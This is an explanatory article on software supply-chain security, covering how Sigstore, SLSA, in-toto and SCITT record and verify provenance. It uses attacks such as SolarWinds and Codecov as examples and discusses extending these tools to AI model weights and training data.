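# Sigstore, SLSA, in-toto and SCITT: Provenance and Transparency for Software and AI Models

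## What problem do these four systems address?

Sigstore, SLSA, in-toto and SCITT are open projects for checking where software came from and how it was made. They belong to software supply-chain security, which deals with what happens to a program between its author and the machine that runs it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") and Sigstore are projects of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which also hosts open-source projects, hosts in-toto. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. Developers designed these systems for ordinary software and have since begun to use them for AI models and datasets.

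Someone who installs a Python package or downloads a language model's weights (the numbers that training produces) receives files under a familiar name. The files alone do not show who made them, what source code or training data went into them, or whether somebody swapped them on the way. Any file or set of files that someone produces and passes on is usually called an artifact.

### From source to user

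A typical package starts as source code in a repository, often on GitHub. A build platform, such as GitHub Actions, fetches that code and the packages it depends on and turns them into an artifact. A registry stores the artifact, and the user's installer downloads it from there.

Package registries differ in how much control they have over how packages are built. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) contrasts Linux distributions with programming language registries. Debian compiles uploaded source code on its own machines and signs the result. Language registries accept uploads from anyone with an account, and the file may come from a developer's laptop or a build server.

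The SLSA specification, now at version 1.2, sorts the possible attacks along this path into nine groups and gives a known case for each.

| Link | What can go wrong | Known case |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A. The producer is malicious | SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware program, was itself malicious |
| Source | B. Someone with ordinary access slips in a bad change | A contractor for the cryptocurrency project SushiSwap pushed code that redirected funds to the contractor |
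| Source | C. An attacker takes over the system that holds the code | An attacker broke into the PHP language's own code server and added two malicious changes |
| Build | D. Someone builds from unofficial code or with unofficial settings | The published version of The Great Suspender, a browser extension, did not come from its supposed source |
| Build | E. An attacker tampers with the build process | SolarWinds |
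| Registry | F. Someone uploads an artifact that the official process did not produce | Codecov |
| Registry | G. Someone alters the artifact in the registry or in transit | A researcher ran mirrors of several popular registries and could have served malicious packages |
| User | H. The user picks the wrong package | An attacker uploaded a package with a name close to that of Browserify |
| User | I. The user runs the software in an unsafe way | Default passwords left in place |

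Each dependency has its own supply chain, with the same nine points where an attacker can get in. In the event-stream case, an attacker controlled a minor dependency and published a malicious version with no matching change in the source code. SLSA does not directly address threats A, H or I. Records of how an artifact was made offer little protection against a producer who intended harm from the start.

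The SolarWinds attack of 2020 shows that a finished product can be compromised even when its source code is clean. The attackers placed an implant on a server that compiled Orion, SolarWinds' program for monitoring computer networks. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped investigate, describes the implant in *SUNSPOT*. Once a second, the implant looked for a running copy of MsBuild.exe, Microsoft's build tool. When it found one, it read the tool's command line from memory to see whether the tool was building Orion. If so, the implant checked that one particular source file had the expected contents, since a mismatch might have broken the build and alerted the developers. It then saved a copy of that file, put a backdoored version in its place, waited for the build tool to exit, and restored the original. Reviewing the code in Orion's repository would therefore not have revealed the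 backdoor.

SolarWinds then signed the compiled file and shipped it as usual. The company estimates that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, according to a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, titled *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. The attackers went on to exploit a smaller group of valuable targets, including the federal government.

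The attack on Codecov came a year later and needed much less skill. Codecov measures how much of a program its tests cover, and its customers ran a Codecov script, the Bash Uploader, inside their own build pipelines. According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021), an attacker extracted a storage key from a leftover layer of a public container image. The key gave write access to the cloud storage from which customers downloaded the script. The attacker's version copied out environment variables, where build pipelines often keep passwords and access keys. The changes began on 31 January 2021, according to CNCF's *Compromise of Codecov Bash Uploader tool*, and nobody reported them until 1 April.

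### Digests, signatures and certificates

A customer caught the Codecov attack by computing the digest of the downloaded script and finding that it differed from the correct digest Codecov had published on GitHub. A digest is the short output of a cryptographic hash function. SHA-256, the most common one, turns an input of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same bytes always give the same digest, and no one knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. There are practical ways to do this for MD5, an older function, and SLSA advises against relying on it.

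The check worked because the digest and the script were stored in different places. If Codecov had kept them in the same storage, the attacker could have replaced both. The check also depended on someone running it, and Codecov conceded that it had never properly documented how to do so.

A digital signature removes the need for a separate safe place. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from a message (in practice, often from the message's digest). Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message, and the check fails if even one bit of the message has changed. It is infeasible to produce a signature that passes without the private key.

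A valid signature therefore proves only that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. It doesn't show whether that person was the key's owner, whether the bytes are safe, or which source code they came from. FireEye, which uncovered the SolarWinds campaign, reported in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) that the backdoored Orion file carried a genuine SolarWinds signature dated 24 March 2020. Customers who checked the signature would have found it valid. Registry signatures have a similar limit. They show that a download matches what somebody uploaded, which helps against a tampered mirror, but Nesbitt points out that a release that a thief uploads with a stolen password gets the same registry signature as a real one.

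A verifier also needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate authority, an organisation that verifiers have decided to trust, signs a certificate stating that a given public key belongs to a given name, such as a web domain or a company. The authority is the weak point because it may issue a certificate to the wrong party, by mistake or after a break-in, and the rightful owner of the name might never find out.

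Private keys and passwords that stay valid for years are a liability because some eventually leak, as Codecov's storage key did. OpenID Connect (OIDC), the protocol behind many "sign in with" buttons, can replace them with short-lived tokens. An identity provider checks who is asking and issues an OIDC token, a small signed message that confirms the requester's identity and soon expires. GitHub can issue one to an automated workflow, identifying the workflow and the repository it runs in. Several registries now accept such tokens instead of a stored password, a practice known as trusted publishing. This leaves less to steal, but the workflow now serves as the credential, and Nesbitt notes that anyone who compromises it can publish a malicious release.

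### Attestations and provenance

According to SLSA, a plain signature over a file carries only a single bit of information, and the signer and verifier have to agree beforehand on what it means. A signature from one key might mean "we released this" and a signature from another "this passed our tests", so each additional claim needs another key.

An attestation writes the claim out and signs the text. It is a machine-readable statement about an artifact, which it identifies by digest, and the signature on it shows only who is making the claim. One key can then sign any number of different claims: that a scanner found no known flaws, say, or that two people reviewed a change. (In hardware security "attestation" means something else, a signed report from a chip about the state of the machine it sits in.)

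Provenance is a record of where an artifact came from and how it was produced, and verifiers usually receive it as an attestation. For a software build, it might identify the output file by its digest and record the workflow, build platform, repository and commit it came from. The verifier compares this record with the provenance expected for the package and rejects the artifact if the two don't match. This check would have been enough to catch the altered script in the Codecov case, because the attacker could write to the storage but could not make the build platform issue provenance for the script.

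The SolarWinds attack is harder to detect with provenance because the attackers were inside the build environment. Provenance from that environment could have listed the correct repository and commit even though the compiler was reading a different file. Provenance is only as trustworthy as the platform that generates it, so SLSA grades build platforms by how well they resist tampering. Even a secure platform will accurately record a malicious build if an attacker controls the workflow, as happened to the Python package Ultralytics in December 2024.

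### Transparency logs

If an attacker obtains a false certificate or attestation and shows it only to the victim, nobody else can object. A transparency log is a public record that makes this secrecy difficult. Anyone can read it, its operator can only add to it, and verifiers can refuse anything that is not in it. Transparency logs were first used for web certificates, and the current specification is *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling. It states that a log does not stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate, but lets the owner of a domain name find out. Similarly, an entry in a software log shows that a claim is public, but the claim may still be false.

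A log could have hundreds of millions of entries, and no verifier wants to download them all to look for one. Logs solve this with a Merkle tree, a structure in which digests are hashed together in pairs until one remains. Take a log with eight entries, d0 to d7:

```
                     root
               /              \
          h0123                h4567
         /     \              /     \
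      h01       h23        h45       h67
     /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
    h0   h1   h2   h3    h4   h5   h6   h7
    |    |    |    |     |    |    |    |
    d0   d1   d2   d3    d4   d5   d6   d7
```

H is the hash function, and || joins two byte strings. Each entry's digest is H(0x00 || entry), and each digest higher up is H(0x01 || left || right). The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish the two kinds of input, so nobody can pass off a pair of digests from the middle of the tree as an entry. The operator signs the root, which depends on every entry below it. If one byte of d3 changes, h3 changes, followed by h23, h0123 and the root.

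Suppose a user holds d3 and wants to know whether it is in the log. The operator supplies an inclusion proof, which here consists of three digests: h2, h01 and h4567. The user computes the rest:

```
h3    = H(0x00 || d3)
h23   = H(0x01 || h2    || h3)
h0123 = H(0x01 || h01   || h23)
root  = H(0x01 || h0123 || h4567)
```

If the last line equals the root that the operator signed, d3 is in the fourth position in the log. To fake this for a missing entry, the operator would have to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest.

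The proof has one digest for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level, so a proof for n entries needs at most log₂ n digests, rounded up. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, a log with a billion entries needs about 30 digests per proof, or 960 bytes with SHA-256. Cloudflare, which monitors the web's certificate logs, has counted about 1.54 billion certificates in one log, where a proof needs at most 31 digests.

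An inclusion proof concerns one state of the log. It would not stop an operator from including d3 today and tomorrow signing a new tree without it. A consistency proof covers this case, by showing that a later tree contains everything in an earlier one, in the same order, with new entries only at the end. Say the user saved the root when the log had six entries. That root was H(0x01 || h0123 || h45). Now the log has eight, and the operator sends h0123, h45 and h67. From the first two the user recomputes the old root and compares it with the saved one. From all three the user computes the new root:

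```
h4567 = H(0x01 || h45   || h67)
root  = H(0x01 || h0123 || h4567)
```

If both match, the first six entries are unchanged. This check requires the user to have kept the old root. *Verifiable data structures*, transparency.dev's guide to the log software Trillian, stresses this requirement because an operator could otherwise alter a record and rebuild the whole tree without the user noticing.

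Neither proof detects an operator who shows one log to the victim and another to everyone else. Each version is consistent with itself, so all its proofs pass. SCITT's documents call this problem equivocation. Laurie and colleagues leave it outside their specification and conclude that users must still treat each log as a trusted third party. The fraud can be detected only if people who have seen different versions compare their roots, which requires outside monitors.

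### Four jobs, and what changes with AI

in-toto defines a format for signed records of the steps in a supply chain. SLSA specifies what the records of a build or a source repository must contain and grades how far a verifier can rely on them. Sigstore lets people and workflows sign under short-lived identities and enters the signatures in a public log called Rekor, where, as OpenSSF's *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* explains, producers can look for signatures in their name that they never made. SCITT standardises logs that accept a signed statement of any kind and return a receipt, a signed proof that the statement is in the log; Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, compare this to having a document notarised.

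All four systems work on digests, and a digest can identify model weights as well as a program. SLSA counts any fixed piece of data as an artifact, including a directory of files "serialized in some way". A large AI model's weights can run to hundreds of gigabytes across dozens of files, and its configuration files also affect how it behaves. The signer and verifier have to agree on how to serialize all these files and reduce them to one digest, which takes a while to compute.

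A software build usually starts from a single commit, while a training run may draw on billions of documents from the web. Some of those documents have since changed or disappeared, and some the developer may have no right to publish.

With some care, developers can make many software builds reproducible, so that the same inputs give a bit-for-bit identical file. An independent party can then rebuild the program and compare digests. Training a model is rarely reproducible in this way, because chips working in parallel may add numbers in a slightly different order each time. The rounding errors then differ, and over many steps so do the weights. Few outsiders could afford to train a large model a second time anyway, so a verifier usually has to rely on the records the developer made during training.

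SLSA traces software back to its source because people can read and analyse source code. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, and even a complete and honest record of how a model was made may lead back to data and weights in which a backdoor is very hard to see.

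## How does in-toto record and check the steps of a supply chain?

in-toto, Latin for "as a whole", began as a way to check every step of a supply chain together. Signing each commit or each package leaves gaps between the steps, where an attacker can swap one step's output before the next step uses it. Attackers once broke into a web server of Linux Mint, a version of Linux, and redirected downloads to a modified disk image, although Linux Mint had signed every package in the image. Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019), in *in-toto*, proposed to close such gaps with a signed plan of the steps, called a layout, and a signed record of each step, called a link.

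The project later added an attestation format that can carry many other kinds of claim. SLSA recommends this format, and many people know in-toto only through it. In a guest post for SLSA, in-toto's maintainers wrote that some SLSA users were surprised to learn that in-toto also defines how to verify a supply chain.

### Layouts and links

The project owner writes and signs the layout. The people and automated systems that carry out the steps, called functionaries, each sign a link for the work they did. The client, usually an installer or package manager, checks the links against the layout before installing anything.

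A layout contains an expiry date, the functionaries' public keys, a list of steps and a list of inspections, which are commands the client runs on the delivered product. For each step, the layout names the keys that may sign for it, the expected command, and rules for the input files (materials) and output files (products). It also sets a threshold, the number of functionaries who must perform the step separately and report the same result.

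A functionary usually runs the step through in-toto-run, which writes a link that lists the command, the digests of the materials and products, and byproducts such as the command's return value. An inspection can then require, for example, that the tests returned 0, the usual code for success.

The artifact rules connect the steps:

| Rule | What it requires or permits |
|---|---|
| CREATE | The file is new in this step |
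| DELETE | The file goes in but does not come out |
| MODIFY | The file goes in and comes out changed |
| ALLOW | The file may be present |
| DISALLOW | The file must not be present |
| REQUIRE | The file must be present |
| MATCH | The file has the same digest as a file in another step's link |

The client applies the rules in order, as a firewall does. It accepts any file that no rule forbids, so in-toto's *Getting started* recommends ending most lists of rules with `DISALLOW *`, which rejects any file the earlier rules did not accept.

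Verification then runs as follows:

1. The client checks the owner's signature on the layout and the expiry date.
2. For each step, it discards links without a valid signature from an authorised key. If fewer links remain than the threshold requires, verification fails.
3. It applies the artifact rules across all the steps.
4. It runs the inspections and applies the rules again, now including the inspections' results.

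The inspections come last so that the client never runs a command on a file that no functionary produced.

### A three-step example

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open AI model, which means training it further on the company's own data. The data team prepares a training file, a training server fine-tunes the model, and a release server packages the result. The layout assigns one key to each step. It has rules only for the materials of the fine-tuning step:

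```
MATCH train.jsonl WITH PRODUCTS FROM prepare-data
ALLOW base.safetensors
DISALLOW *
```

Only the MATCH rule compares digests. (A real layout would also need an inspection to compare the downloaded package with the last link.) An honest run produces these links, with the digests shortened:

```
prepare-data   products:   train.jsonl         7c1e...
fine-tune      materials:  train.jsonl         7c1e...
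                           base.safetensors    90ab...
               products:   tuned.safetensors   d2f4...
package        materials:  tuned.safetensors   d2f4...
               products:   model.tar           58c0...
```

An attacker who can write to the company's shared storage replaces `train.jsonl` after the data team has finished. The training server records the digest of the file it receives, say `e05b...`. The data team's link records `7c1e...`, so the client detects the mismatch and rejects the model. To hide the swap, the attacker would need to forge a link from the data team or the training server.

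If the attacker instead replaces `tuned.safetensors` on its way to the release server, the digests in the last two signed links will differ. No rule compares them, so the client accepts the model. The owner could fix this by adding a `MATCH` rule and a `DISALLOW *` rule to the packaging step.

An attacker could also replace the base model before fine-tuning without being detected, because ALLOW checks a file's name but not its digest. No MATCH rule would catch documents poisoned before the data team collected them, because the team would record the poisoned file as its own product and every later digest would match it.

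A link also lists only the files that someone told the tool to record. If the training script reads a second data file that nobody told the tool to record, the link omits it, so `DISALLOW *` can't reject it.

Even the swap that the MATCH rule catches is detected late, because only the client runs the checks. The training server would already have trained on the altered file. X41 D-Sec (2023), a security company that audited in-toto, considered this the most severe issue it found. If the altered file were a script that the server runs, the script could take over the server and make it sign a link with the expected digest. The in-toto project responded in *Security Audit '23* (2023) that it had known of the problem for years. It advises functionaries to keep the tool that writes the links strictly separate from any work on untrusted files.

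### Stolen keys and past attacks

An attacker who steals a functionary's key can forge links only for that functionary's step. With a test server's key, the attacker can claim that failing software passed its tests. With a build server's key, they can backdoor the product, within the limits that the layout's rules set for that step. The owner's key is far more valuable because its holder can write a new layout, so Torres-Arias and colleagues recommend keeping it offline.

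Thresholds make key theft harder to exploit, because the attacker needs several keys. In one deployment, independent organisations rebuild Debian packages, and the client accepts a package only if enough of them produced the same file. This works only for steps that give the same output every time, so it would not usually help with the fine-tuning step in the example.

Torres-Arias and colleagues studied 30 supply-chain attacks from January 2010 to January 2019. For each attack, they worked out what access the attacker had and whether three existing in-toto deployments would have detected it. The deployments belonged to Datadog, which sells monitoring software; the Reproducible Builds project, which works with Debian; and a "cloud native" project that builds and deploys its software in containers.

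| Deployment | Detected, no stolen key (23 attacks) | Detected, stolen key (7 attacks) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog | 23 | 7 | 30 (100%) |
| Reproducible Builds | 23 | 4 | 27 (90%) |
| Cloud native | 23 | 2 | 25 (83%) |

The differences come mostly from thresholds. The cloud native deployment had none and would have missed five attacks, including the 2017 attack on the computer-cleaning program CCleaner, which put a backdoor into a build that users downloaded more than 2 million times. Reproducible Builds had a threshold on the build step and would have caught the CCleaner attack, but it would have missed three others that Datadog's threshold on packaging would have stopped.

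These figures are the in-toto designers' own estimate of how their system would have performed. They had to guess at some attackers' access, and for NotPetya, which spread through Ukrainian accounting software, they assumed a key had been stolen without knowing whether one had. The figures also hold only if each victim had a well-written layout and its users checked it. None of the attackers had reason to plan around in-toto. The figures are good evidence that most known attacks left a mismatch that a layout could have exposed, but they don't predict how often in-toto would stop attackers who know about it.

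In-toto might not have caught the SolarWinds attack, which became public a year after the paper. Links, like provenance, are unreliable when the build server itself is compromised, so the attack could have passed every rule. A threshold that required a matching build from a second, clean machine would have exposed the attack if the build was reproducible.

In Datadog's deployment, checking the links and layout added less than 0.6 seconds to an installation. The in-toto files took up about 19% of the package repository, largely because Datadog recorded every file in the pipeline, including some it never shipped.

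### The attestation format

A link describes a step in terms of files, a command and the command's output. This suits a build, but a code review or a vulnerability scan has results of its own that a verifier may want to check. The in-toto Attestation Framework therefore puts the claim itself, the predicate, inside a common structure called a Statement. A Statement that the packaged model passed its tests could look like this:

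```
{
  "_type": "<in-toto Statement, version 1>",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "model.tar", "digest": { "sha256": "58c0..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "<test result, version 0.1>",
  "predicate": { "result": "PASSED", ... }
}
```

A Statement's subject identifies one or more artifacts. The in-toto *Statement layer specification* makes the name optional and requires verifiers to match artifacts by digest alone, so a renamed file still matches. A subject may list digests from several hash functions, and an artifact matches if any one of them does. The producer and verifier therefore have to agree on which functions to accept. A verifier that accepted MD5 could mistake a forged file for the real one, even if the Statement also listed a SHA-256 digest.

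The predicate type is a fixed identifier that tells the verifier how to read the predicate. The project reviews proposals for new types, so that different organisations' tools can read the same claims. The main ones are:

| Predicate type | What it records |
|---|---|
| Link | One supply-chain step, as in the 2019 framework |
| SLSA Provenance | How a build platform produced an artifact |
| SLSA Verification Summary | A verifier's decision about an artifact |
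| SPDX and CycloneDX | A software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists an artifact's components |
| Vulnerabilities | The results of a vulnerability scan |
| Test Result | Which tests ran, and whether they passed |
| Runtime Trace | What a monitoring program observed during a step, such as files read |
| SCAI | Attributes of an artifact or tool, such as a compiler's security settings |

The link from the 2019 framework is now one of many predicate types. Its products have moved to the Statement's subject, and its materials and command remain in the predicate.

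A Statement needs a signature, and for this in-toto recommends DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope). The envelope holds the payload (here the Statement), a payload type and one or more signatures. The signer does not sign the payload alone. According to pkg.go.dev, a documentation site for the Go programming language, the signature covers this string:

```
"DSSEv1" SP LEN(type) SP type SP LEN(payload) SP payload
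```

SP is a space and LEN is the length in bytes. The payload type for every in-toto Statement is `application/vnd.in-toto+json`, as Google Cloud's documentation notes. It is 28 bytes long, so for a Statement of 612 bytes the signed string begins:

```
DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 612 {"_type": ...
```

The signed string includes the payload's type, so changing the type makes the signature invalid. If the signature covered only the payload, an attacker could change the type without invalidating the signature. A program might then read the same bytes in another format, where they could mean something the signer never intended. The signed string also includes the lengths of the type and payload, which show where each begins and ends, so an attacker cannot move bytes from one to the other.

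DSSE signs the payload's exact bytes. Some signature schemes first convert JSON data to a standard form, because two programs may write the same data with different spacing or field order. DSSE avoids that step, which is complicated and a source of security bugs. The envelope may also include a key ID to help the verifier find the right public key. Under version 1.0.2 of the protocol (DSSE, 2024), the signature does not cover this ID, so a verifier should treat it only as a hint.

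A set of valid attestations does not show whether any are missing. If nobody tested the model, a verifier will detect the omission only if it has a rule that requires a test result. Cappos and Torres-Arias (2023), in *in-toto Due Diligence for CNCF Graduation*, point out that a signed SBOM can be accurate even when someone has skipped the tests or packaged a different file from the one the build produced. A layout can reject both cases. They concede that a careful organisation could run all these checks itself before signing an SBOM, but argue that it would end up rebuilding in-toto.

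### What in-toto leaves to others

in-toto does not supply the first key. A client can check a layout only if it already has the owner's public key from a source it trusts. Datadog distributes its keys and layouts through The Update Framework (TUF), a system for securing software updates that the same research group developed. Sigstore's short-lived identities offer another way.

TUF also addresses the replay of old records. An attacker could send a client last year's release with last year's links and layout, all properly signed, and in-toto would accept them if the layout had not expired. The 2023 audit raised this problem, and the project replied that preventing such replays is outside in-toto's scope. An attacker could also combine an old link with newer ones, unless the owner gives the steps different names for each release.

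The in-toto framework has no public log. The layout and links come with the product. An owner who wants others to be able to detect a forged layout has to publish these records in a log such as Sigstore's or one built to the SCITT standard.

In-toto also does not check whether a step is worth doing. A layout may send unreviewed code to an untrusted server. Version 1.0 of the specification (in-toto, 2023) calls this "an incredibly insecure configuration" but leaves it to other tools to block it. A test step can pass even if its tests check almost nothing. For AI models, a link can show that an evaluation script ran on certain weights, but somebody still has to decide whether the script measures anything useful.

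Someone also has to write the layout and keep it current. A new build server needs a new key in the layout, a change in the pipeline may need new rules, and the owner has to sign a replacement before the old layout expires. CNCF TAG Security's *in-toto security self-assessment* recommends in-toto mainly for projects that already have documented or automated processes, and suggests that others may have more urgent work, such as signing their commits.

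### Governance and use

in-toto is a project of the Linux Foundation under CNCF. Santiago Torres-Arias, the first author of the 2019 paper and now a professor at Purdue University, leads it, and a steering committee oversees its specifications and software. CNCF accepted in-toto in August 2019 and moved it to "graduated", the highest of its maturity levels, on 10 February 2025, according to CNCF's *in-toto*, the project's page. To graduate, the project had to publish case studies from users and improve its governance.

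The attestation format has clearly spread much further than layouts, although nobody seems to have published a count of the layouts in use. In 2023 Cappos and Torres-Arias named two long-standing users of in-toto as a standalone tool, Datadog and Reproducible Builds. They also listed uses of the attestation format, including GitHub's records for npm packages, Docker's build tool, the vulnerability scanner Trivy and the build system that SolarWinds introduced after the attack. in-toto attestations were also the second most common type of signature in Sigstore's public service.

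Work in 2026 continues to build on the format. SLSA's *Dependency provenance* describes a draft predicate for recording how an organisation takes in outside packages. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a predicate for the work of AI coding agents, and describes a Statement in a DSSE envelope as the form that verifiers already parse. Under this proposal, a separate policy engine would check the claims instead of an in-toto layout.

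The difference in effort probably explains much of this. A build platform can generate attestations for all its users, who may not have to do anything, whereas each project must choose its own steps, keys and rules before it can use a layout. Layouts have also been slow to support the newer format. In 2023 the maintainers were still developing a version that could apply rules to every predicate type, and when CNCF (2025) announced in-toto's graduation, better support for writing such policies was still on the roadmap.

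## What do SLSA's levels require, and what does its provenance record?

The in-toto format can carry almost any claim about a build, in whatever detail the signer chooses. SLSA specifies what a build record must contain and grades build platforms by how hard it would be for an attacker to fake one. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, takes a similar approach to source code repositories. It remains the latest approved version, and SLSA's *Dependency Track*, a draft for a future release, still listed it as current in late November 2026.

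### Tracks and levels

SLSA divides its requirements into tracks, each covering one part of the supply chain. Version 1.2 has a Build track with levels 1 to 3 and a Source track with levels 1 to 4. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it, and level 0 means that level 1 has not been met. The tracks are independent, so a package can reach Build level 3 even if nobody reviews its source code. "SLSA level 3" is therefore ambiguous without the name of the track.

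The "SLSA 4" that many people still describe as the top grade for a build comes from version 0.1, the 2021 draft, which had a single scale of four levels. Each level mixed requirements for source, builds and provenance, as OpenSSF's *Draft Version 1.0 of SLSA Open for Comments* (2023) explains, so a weakness in one area held back the whole grade. Version 1.0 split the scale into tracks and kept only the Build track, without its highest level. The old level 4 required, among other things, that builds use no undeclared dependencies and give reproducible results. SLSA now lists these only as ideas for a possible Build level 4.

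### The Build track

SLSA distinguishes a build platform's control plane from its tenants, the people and projects that run builds on it. Tenants decide what happens inside a build. The control plane starts the builds and, from level 2 up, writes the provenance. The levels mostly measure how well the platform protects the control plane from its tenants, and the tenants from one another.

Build level 1 requires provenance to exist. The provenance must identify the output by digest and describe how the build ran, but it may be incomplete and unsigned, and the build platform may be a developer's laptop. Level 1 does not stop attackers, since anyone can forge an unsigned record, but it helps catch mistakes, such as a release built from a commit that never reached the official repository.

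Build level 2 requires a hosted platform, such as GitHub Actions, that generates and signs the provenance itself. Someone who alters the artifact or the provenance after the build cannot produce a matching signature. The platform also needs some control to stop tenants from tampering with provenance, but SLSA sets no minimum strength for it. Such a control may deter an employee who could be fired or prosecuted for getting around it, but a determined attacker who can run code inside a build may still be able to tamper with the provenance.

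Build level 3 is meant to stop an attacker such as an insider, a thief with a project's credentials or another customer of the same platform. The platform must keep the signing key in a secure store that build steps cannot reach. The control plane must generate or check every field of the provenance except the output's digest, which build steps may report themselves. A malicious build could therefore claim to have produced a well-known package that it never built, but the attacker gains nothing because the provenance still names the malicious build's own repository.

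Level 3 also requires the platform to isolate builds from each other, even when they belong to the same project. It has five rules:

- A build cannot access any of the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
- Two builds that overlap in time cannot influence each other, for example by altering each other's memory.
- A build cannot persist in or influence the environment of a later build. The platform must create a fresh environment for each one.
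- A build cannot insert false entries into a cache that another build uses, an attack known as cache poisoning. The output must be identical whether or not the platform uses the cache.
- The platform cannot open services that allow remote influence on a build, unless the provenance records all such interactions as external parameters.

Cache poisoning is the least obvious of these attacks. Platforms save time by storing compiled files and reusing them when the same source file appears again. Suppose a platform looks up stored files only by the digest of the source file. An attacker compiles the project's genuine `auth.cc`, but with a compiler option that replaces the call to its password check with "true". The next legitimate build reuses this compiled file. Its provenance correctly lists the official source code, but the program accepts any password. The platform could prevent this by including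 the compiler and its options in the lookup, provided that build steps cannot write to the cache directly. Attackers have since published malicious versions of TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, with valid provenance, and people dispute which level that provenance had reached.

The last rule covers platforms that let a project's owner log in to a running build to fix problems. An attacker with the owner's account could use this access to change the build. Level 3 requires the provenance to record the login, so a verifier that does not expect it will reject the artifact.

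Level 3 assumes that the platform is trustworthy. In the SolarWinds case, a fresh environment for each build would have made it harder for the implant to remain on the build server until Orion was built. But an attacker with administrator access to the platform could add the implant to every fresh environment. SLSA says only that higher levels make such an attack more difficult, and tells verifiers to choose carefully which platforms they trust. A platform's operator may assess its own level or hire an outside auditor. A group of independent rebuilders can also serve as the platform, but they offer little extra protection if they all run the same vulnerable software.

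A build can qualify for SLSA level 3 even if it is poorly designed. For example, it may download a script from the web and run it, or send work to a machine outside the platform.

### The Source track

Good build records trace software back to a commit, but somebody could have added malicious code in that commit. The Source track grades how well a source control system, such as GitHub with its settings, protects the code.

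| Level | What it requires | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | A version control system that gives every revision a fixed identifier and can display changes in readable form | No particular attack, but everyone can refer to exactly the same code |
| Source 2 | Nobody can rewrite a branch's history or move a release tag, and the system records who made each change and when | An attacker who releases malicious code and then erases the commit, points an existing tag at malicious code, or commits under someone else's name |
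| Source 3 | The system continuously enforces the organisation's own rules on protected branches and records that it did so | A change that skips a required check, such as a test |
| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change to a protected branch | A single insider, or a thief with one person's account, who adds malicious code alone |

A project can claim to enforce a rule only for the period in which the rule has been continuously in force. If a project starts to require tests when its main branch is at revision *a*, the claim begins with the next revision, *b*. If an administrator switches the rule off to push a change and then switches it back on, the period starts again. Otherwise, the project could claim that it enforces testing and leave out the change pushed while the rule was off.

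The two people required for level 4 can be an author and a reviewer, or two reviewers. They must approve the final version, so an attacker cannot get approval for a harmless change and then edit it. Approval in a copy of the repository doesn't count in the original. SLSA allows an organisation to exempt a trusted robot, such as one that updates dependencies, although its list of threats recommends that people review robots' changes too.

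SLSA lists three attacks that two-party review does not address. Two trusted people may collude, a malicious change may look harmless, and a reviewer may approve a change without reading it.

The Source track is new, and tools for it are still appearing. García Veytia (2026) announced that an OpenSSF event in October 2026 would include demonstrations of a tool that brings a repository into the track and of a test suite that checks whether different SLSA tools produce compatible data.

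### What build provenance records

SLSA recommends, but does not require, that build provenance be an in-toto Statement with SLSA's own predicate type. A platform may use another format, even at level 3, if it contains the same information and the package registry or the consumer accepts it. Provenance in the recommended format does not imply a high level, since it may come from a level 1 build.

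Here is a simplified record for an invented package called `parser`. Real records use full web addresses for the repository and for the identifiers in angle brackets.

```
{
  "_type": "<in-toto Statement, version 1>",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "parser-2.1.tar.gz", "digest": { "sha256": "4be1..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "<SLSA provenance, version 1>",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
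      "buildType": "<GitHub Actions workflow, version 1>",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "acme/parser",
        "ref": "refs/tags/v2.1",
        "workflow": "release.yml"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "uri": "acme/parser@refs/tags/v2.1",
          "digest": { "gitCommit": "7fd1..." } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "<GitHub-hosted runner>" },
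      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "run-8812",
        "startedOn": "2026-11-03T09:14:02Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-11-03T09:16:40Z"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The predicate has two halves. `buildDefinition` describes the inputs, and `runDetails` describes this particular run.

| Field | Required? | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| `buildType` | Yes | The kind of build, which tells a verifier how to interpret the parameters |
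| `externalParameters` | Yes | Inputs that a tenant can set, such as the repository, tag and workflow |
| `internalParameters` | No | Settings that the platform chose itself |
| `resolvedDependencies` | No | Files that the build fetched, including the source code, ideally with their digests |
| `builder.id` | Yes | The build platform |
| `metadata` | No | An identifier for the run, and when it started and finished |
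| `byproducts` | No | Other files that may help an investigation, such as logs |

The external parameters matter most to a verifier because an attacker may have chosen them. At level 3 they must be complete, so a tenant has no unrecorded way to influence the build. SLSA advises platforms to keep them few and simple. If they contained a list of build commands, the list might change with every release and nobody could predict it. If the commands are in a file in the repository, the provenance only has to name the repository and the file. Verifiers need not check internal parameters, since anyone who accepts the provenance already trusts the platform.

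In the example, the tag `v2.1` is an external parameter and the commit it pointed to is a resolved dependency. The commit's digest identifies the exact source code even if someone moves the tag later. The list of dependencies may be incomplete, because SLSA requires only a best effort to fill it in, even at level 3. If a company recorded a training run as a build, its provenance could meet level 3 and still leave out some of the training data.

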